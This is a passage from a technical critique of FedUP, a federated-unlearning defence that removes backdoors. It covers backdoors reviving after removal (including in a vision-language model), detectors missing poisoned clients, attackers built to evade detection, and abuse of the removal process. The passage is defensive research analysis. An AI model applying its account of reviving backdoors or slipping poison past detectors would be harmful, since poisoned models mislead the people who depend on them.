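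*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) describes a similar experiment on a model that answers questions about images. After Fine-Pruning or CLP (which struggled with federated models in the Lockdown experiments), as few as 50 poisoned examples restored a high attack success rate. The paper's own method slowed the backdoor's return considerably. But the comparison doesn't include a never-poisoned model, which might also have learned the backdoor quickly from those examples.

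An attacker may not need to retrain the model to revive a backdoor. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) cites studies in which attackers did so by adding a small, calculated disturbance to each triggered image, using only the model's answers to their queries. This threat to FedUP is more realistic than retraining, because banned clients can no longer send updates but may still be able to use the finished model.

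*Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) reports this kind of test for a pruning defence. On images of German traffic signs, the revived attack succeeded less than 50% of the time in half the scenarios and at least 50% of the time in the rest. One of the two rival defences resisted slightly better and the other about equally well. Here too, the comparison should include a clean model, since small, calculated changes to an image can fool unpoisoned networks, as Dao and colleagues found with optimised triggers.

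None of these experiments used federated averaging or FedUP, and the adapters that Fu and Gao studied contain less than 1% of a model's weights. Recovery by many benign clients might erase more of the poison than these defences did. Still, the results are a good reason not to treat a low attack success rate as proof that the poison is gone.

### How to settle the dispute

A decisive experiment would ban the attackers, apply FedUP, NoT or no removal step to copies of the same poisoned model, and compare the results with a retrained model. It would measure attack success and benign accuracy immediately after removal and after every recovery round, continuing for perhaps 100 rounds instead of stopping when benign accuracy returns.

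Attack success after FedUP should fall or stay level if Romandini and colleagues are right about recovery, but drop at removal and then climb if Li and colleagues are right. Running the experiment with $\alpha$ at 1 and at 0.1, and with one attacker and with many, would show whether the disagreement comes from the data, the number of attackers or the removal method.

The researchers should then train the recovered and retrained models on the same few poisoned examples and count the steps each needs before the attack works. They should also try the calculated disturbances on both. If the recovered model is no easier to attack than the retrained one, FedUP has removed the backdoor as thoroughly as these tests can detect. If it relearns the attack in fewer steps, the difference measures the poison that ordinary tests missed.

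## What happens when malicious clients are misidentified or missing

In the removal experiments so far, FedUP's server had a perfect list of malicious clients, and those clients were attacking in the round it examined. If the server mislabels a client, it puts that client's model in the wrong average, benign or malicious, and an attacker who is absent that round is left out of both.

### A theorem that takes detection for granted

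The FedUP paper's minority theorem allows up to $\lfloor (N-1)/2 \rfloor$ malicious clients out of $N$, or nine out of 20. In the proof, Romandini and colleagues assume that current detectors can't separate malicious from benign clients when most clients are malicious. They then treat detection as successful whenever most clients are benign. This doesn't follow, because a benign majority can be necessary for detection without being sufficient.

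Theorems about rival methods explicitly require that all malicious clients be detected. Cao and colleagues list this among the conditions when they prove a limit on how far a model recovered by FedRecover can be from a retrained one. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) do the same for their own method in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Federated Unlearning*. FedUP's theorem needs the same condition.

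Cao and colleagues also wanted FedRecover to be as accurate as retraining when the detector makes mistakes. This is a fair standard, because retraining can't correct the detector's mistakes either. An attacker the detector missed would take part in the retraining.

### Removing a benign client by mistake

Romandini and colleagues tested one kind of mistake, in which the server wrongly flagged a single benign client. In these backdoor experiments, the server pruned the model at the usual rate for that setting and excluded the client.

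| Data | Clients (malicious) | Test accuracy: before → after | Accuracy on the removed client's data: before → after | Recovery rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IID | 10 (4) | 76% → 76% | 99% → 86% | 2 |
| IID | 20 (9) | 75% → 74% | 98% → 83% | 3 |
| Non-IID | 10 (4) | 75% → 74% | 91% → 80% | 2 |
| Non-IID | 20 (9) | 75% → 73% | 87% → 82% | 5 |

Test accuracy fell by two points at most. Accuracy on the removed client's images fell by 5 to 15 points but stayed above test accuracy. Romandini and colleagues see the remaining accuracy as good, because the client's data was valid. Some of the fall is probably harmless, since a model does better on images it has trained on than on new ones, and this model had stopped training on the client's images. Recovery took five rounds in the last row, more than in any of the 30 removals of real attackers.

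A single false alarm therefore seems to do little harm. However, the real attackers stayed in training throughout, and removing a benign client raised their share of the clients from 40% to 44% in the smaller group and from 45% to 47% in the larger one. If the server followed the published algorithm and flagged only one client, it also treated all the attackers as benign.

This undermines the paper's explanation of the result. Romandini and colleagues argue that a wrongly flagged client resembles the benign average, so pruning removes only unusual weights that matter little. But if four of the nine clients in that average are malicious, a benign client will differ from it most on the weights where benign and malicious clients diverge. FedUP may have pruned some poisoned weights by accident, and the attackers could then have restored them through further training. The paper doesn't give malicious-data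 accuracy for this test, so we can't tell whether the backdoor survived.

The choice of client also matters, because the benign clients that detectors flag tend to have unusual data, which may be the hardest to replace. The paper doesn't say how the researchers chose the client to remove.

### Counting an attacker as benign

The FedUP paper does not measure how much poison remains when a detector misses some attackers, but the ten-client example gives an idea of what to expect. Weight A is again 0.45 in all seven benign models and −0.05 in all three malicious ones.

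| Server's list | Average of clients it considers benign | Average of clients it considers malicious | Size of gap | Where the weight settles afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.450 | −0.050 | 0.500 | 0.600 |
| One attacker missed | 0.388 | −0.050 | 0.438 | 0.475 |
| One benign client wrongly added | 0.450 | 0.075 | 0.375 | 0.600 |
| All attackers missed, one benign client flagged | 0.283 | 0.450 | 0.167 | 0.267 |

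When the server misses one attacker, only seven of the eight clients it treats as benign really are, so the measured gap between benign and malicious weights shrinks to seven eighths of its true size. If all the attackers send the same update, this alone does no harm, because every gap shrinks by the same proportion, the ranking stays the same and FedUP prunes the same weights.

The ranking becomes more vulnerable to chance differences between clients. The part of the squared gap caused by poison falls by 23%. The part caused by random variation rises by 31% because the malicious average now contains two clients instead of three.

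Missing an attacker matters more if the attackers each change different weights. Suppose only one attacker changes a certain weight, by 0.5. With a correct list, the gap is 0.5 / 3 = 0.167. If the server counts that attacker as benign, the gap is 0.5 / 8 = 0.063, and the weight's score falls to about a seventh of what it should be. FedUP could then prune the weights changed by the identified attackers but not this weight.

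In either case, the missed attacker takes part in the recovery rounds and all later training, so weight A settles at 0.475 in the second row instead of 0.60, whatever value pruning gave it. The last row resembles the false-alarm experiment, and there the weight ends up further from 0.60 than before the removal.

### How often detectors miss

Dao and colleagues tested six detectors with 10% of clients malicious. The table shows their results for a fixed trigger. Recall is the share of malicious updates that the detector flagged, and precision is the share of flagged updates that were malicious. The last column gives the share of benign updates that the detector flagged in rounds without attackers.

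| Detector | CIFAR-10: recall | CIFAR-10: precision | Handwritten characters: recall | Handwritten characters: precision | Handwritten characters: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 11.5% | 4.1% | 69.4% | 13.5% | 39.3% |
| DeepSight | 10.4% | 6.7% | 93.7% | 58.1% | 25.6% |
| RFLBAT | 36.2% | 26.3% | 23.5% | 18.1% | 7.7% |
| Multi-Krum | 83.0% | 83.0% | 26.3% | 26.3% | 0.0% |
| BackdoorIndicator | 66.6% | 10.7% | 42.7% | 29.5% | 99.1% |
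| FLDetector | 20.0% | 40.0% | 21.4% | 10.6% | 5% |

None of the detection methods did well on both datasets. Multi-Krum was the best on CIFAR-10, but the researchers gave it the number of malicious updates in each round, which a real server wouldn't know. BackdoorIndicator caught two thirds of the malicious updates on CIFAR-10, mostly by flagging nearly every client. Its precision was 10.7%, and the attacked rounds had about 1.5 attackers among ten clients on average, so it flagged roughly nine of the ten.

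FLDetector missed about four fifths of the malicious updates on both datasets. This matters because Romandini and colleagues cite FLDetector to justify assuming that detection happens while attackers are active.

A server can ban a client after catching it once, so it doesn't have to catch every malicious update. If FLDetector's errors on handwritten characters were independent from round to round, an attacker who took part in ten rounds would have a 91% chance of being caught. But even a 5% false-alarm rate would give a benign client a 40% chance of being banned over the same ten rounds. With nine benign clients for every attacker, the server would ban about four times as many benign clients as attackers.

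Abacha and colleagues found similar problems with other detectors on non-IID data. Three often caught fewer than 35% of attackers on simple greyscale images. A fourth, FedGrad, caught 1% of the attackers who used Neurotoxin, a technique that avoids the weights benign clients change most, and wrongly flagged 98% to 100% of the benign clients. If FedUP relied on FedGrad's results, it would start from an average almost entirely of malicious models and exclude nearly every client that could repair it.

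Some results are much better. *FedLAW*, the method in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025), often had a recall close to 100% against label flipping, backdoors and other attacks when 10% to 40% of clients were malicious, though its recall fell to 70% in one setting on handwritten digits. Like many of the good results in this field, these figures come from the method's developers, whereas Dao and colleagues compared other people's detectors.

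Attackers can also adapt. *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (Subramanian, Khan and Islam, 2026) describes a backdoor attack designed to limit the signs that the paper's own detector looks for. Attack success was above 99% with Multi-Krum or AlignIns as the defence, but 1.5% with that detector. A server that combines several kinds of evidence may therefore do better, at least until attackers adapt to that combination.

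### Missed updates add up

Even a high detection rate may not be enough against a long attack. *TrojanDam* reports tests of two detectors against continuous attacks. In BackdoorIndicator, the server plants a harmless artificial backdoor in the global model and checks what happens to it in the models clients return. The detector missed attacks early in training, and attack success reached 40% before detection became reliable. FreqFed, which converts updates into frequencies and then looks for unusual updates, caught about 80% of poisoned updates in the first 100 rounds and fewer later.

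When four of the ten clients in each round were malicious and each trained on a piece of the trigger, FreqFed did better at first, catching over 90% of their updates. Yet attack success reached about 40% by training round 600, 170 rounds into the attack. At a 90% detection rate, FreqFed would have missed roughly 70 poisoned updates by then. Detection later fell below 80%, and attack success rose above 90%.

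*TrojanDam* attributes the decline to the missed updates. As these updates poison the global model, the attackers have less left to change, so their new updates look more like those of benign clients. Testing detectors under difficult conditions helps the paper's case, since it proposes a defence that doesn't rely on detection, but the explanation is plausible. The same effect is a problem for FedUP because it shrinks the gap that FedUP measures on unopposed weights.

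### Rounds without attackers

In Dao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 setting, the server draws ten of 100 clients at random each round, and ten of the 100 are malicious. The probability that a round contains no attackers is

$$\frac{90}{100}\times\frac{89}{99}\times\cdots\times\frac{81}{91}\approx 0.33$$

In about a third of rounds, FedUP would have no malicious average to compute, even if the server had a perfect list of attackers. Another 41% of rounds contain exactly one attacker, and only about a quarter contain two or more. When one attacker is compared with nine other clients, random variation adds nearly five times as much to the expected squared gap as it does when six attackers are compared with 14 benign clients.

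Sampling more clients per round makes it less likely that a round has no attackers. With 30 clients per round and the same share of attackers, as in Dao and colleagues' setting for handwritten characters, only about 4% of rounds would have none. A lone attacker is harder to observe. *Not All Retained Clients Are Equal* (2026) describes tests of federated unlearning with one malicious client among 64 and 16 clients sampled per round, so that client is absent from three quarters of the rounds.

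Attackers won't be missing from the latest round if the detector flags them from the updates they have just sent. But if the detector needs evidence from several rounds, or if the server learns about an attack some other way, the latest round may not include the attackers. The server would then have to go back to an earlier round that does, which it can do only if it saved every client's update from that round and the global model the clients started from.

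For a ResNet-18 and ten clients per round, saving the clients' updates takes about half a gigabyte per round. Five saved rounds would give the server a better than 99% chance of finding at least one attacker. For a 95% chance of covering all ten attackers, it would need about 50 rounds, or 25 gigabytes. It can't just save each client's most recent update, because FedUP compares clients that started from the same model.

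Romandini and colleagues criticise FedRecover for storing old updates, but FedUP may also need to store some, though fewer, if only a sample of clients takes part in each round. The FedUP paper doesn't discuss sampling or explain how to apply a mask from an old round to a newer model. The server could apply the mask to the latest average of the benign clients, but that would need separate testing.

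### Attacks on the removal process

Attackers can also exploit the removal process itself. Chen, Lin and colleagues showed in *FedMUA* (2025) that a client can misuse requests to forget its own data to make the model give wrong results for someone else's data. In their example, one bank causes a shared model to give another bank's customer a poor credit rating. FedUP avoids this attack because the server doesn't accept removal requests from clients.

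BadUnlearn, from Wang and colleagues, is closer to FedUP's situation. Some malicious clients behave normally during training, so there is no reason to flag them, and then interfere with the removal. In a test on handwritten digits where the server used plain averaging, the attack success rate after FedRecover was zero without interference and 98% with it. When the server combined updates in a more robust way, the rate was 2% or 3%.

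The researchers didn't test FedUP, but its recovery rounds use plain averaging and include every client the server hasn't flagged. Cao and colleagues argue that undetected attackers can do only limited harm during FedRecover because clients send new updates in only a few rounds. FedUP's recovery is even shorter, but ordinary training resumes afterwards, so undetected attackers would have more time to do harm.

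Romandini and colleagues focus on a third kind of abuse, in which attackers keep triggering removals to stop the model from converging. They propose a minimum interval between removals and suggest ten rounds. If the detector flags more clients during the interval, the server waits until it ends and removes their influence in a single pruning step. They present resistance to this attack as a theorem, but prove it only by pointing out that the limit exists.

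The limit does bound the damage. If each recovery takes one to five rounds, as in the paper's tests, even constant triggering would leave the model recovered at least half the time. Attackers would also lose a client with every removal, unless they could rejoin under new identities or get the detector to flag benign clients instead.

This delays pruning by up to ten rounds, or about five on average if detections are evenly spread. The paper doesn't say whether the server bans flagged clients immediately or only when it prunes. If they stay until then, they can continue poisoning the model. If the server bans them immediately, they will be missing from the latest round when the interval ends, and FedUP will again have no malicious clients to compare with benign ones.

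The server should ban flagged clients immediately and save the round in which the detector caught them, but check whether their influence is still there before it prunes. Benign clients repair the model while the server waits, so a mask from the start of the interval could be out of date by the end. Weight A would have recovered from 0.30 to 0.599 after nine rounds, and pruning it then would only undo the repair. Real models recover less neatly, and ten rounds without pruning weren't enough to eliminate the backdoors in the paper's ablation.

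A minimum interval also can't compensate for an unreliable detector. FLAME flagged 39% of benign updates in attack-free rounds on handwritten characters, or about 12 of the 30 clients in each round. A server that relied on FLAME would have new clients to remove every time the ten-round interval ended, so it would keep pruning the model even if nobody was attacking. A longer interval would reduce the damage from these false alarms but would also leave real poison in the model for longer.
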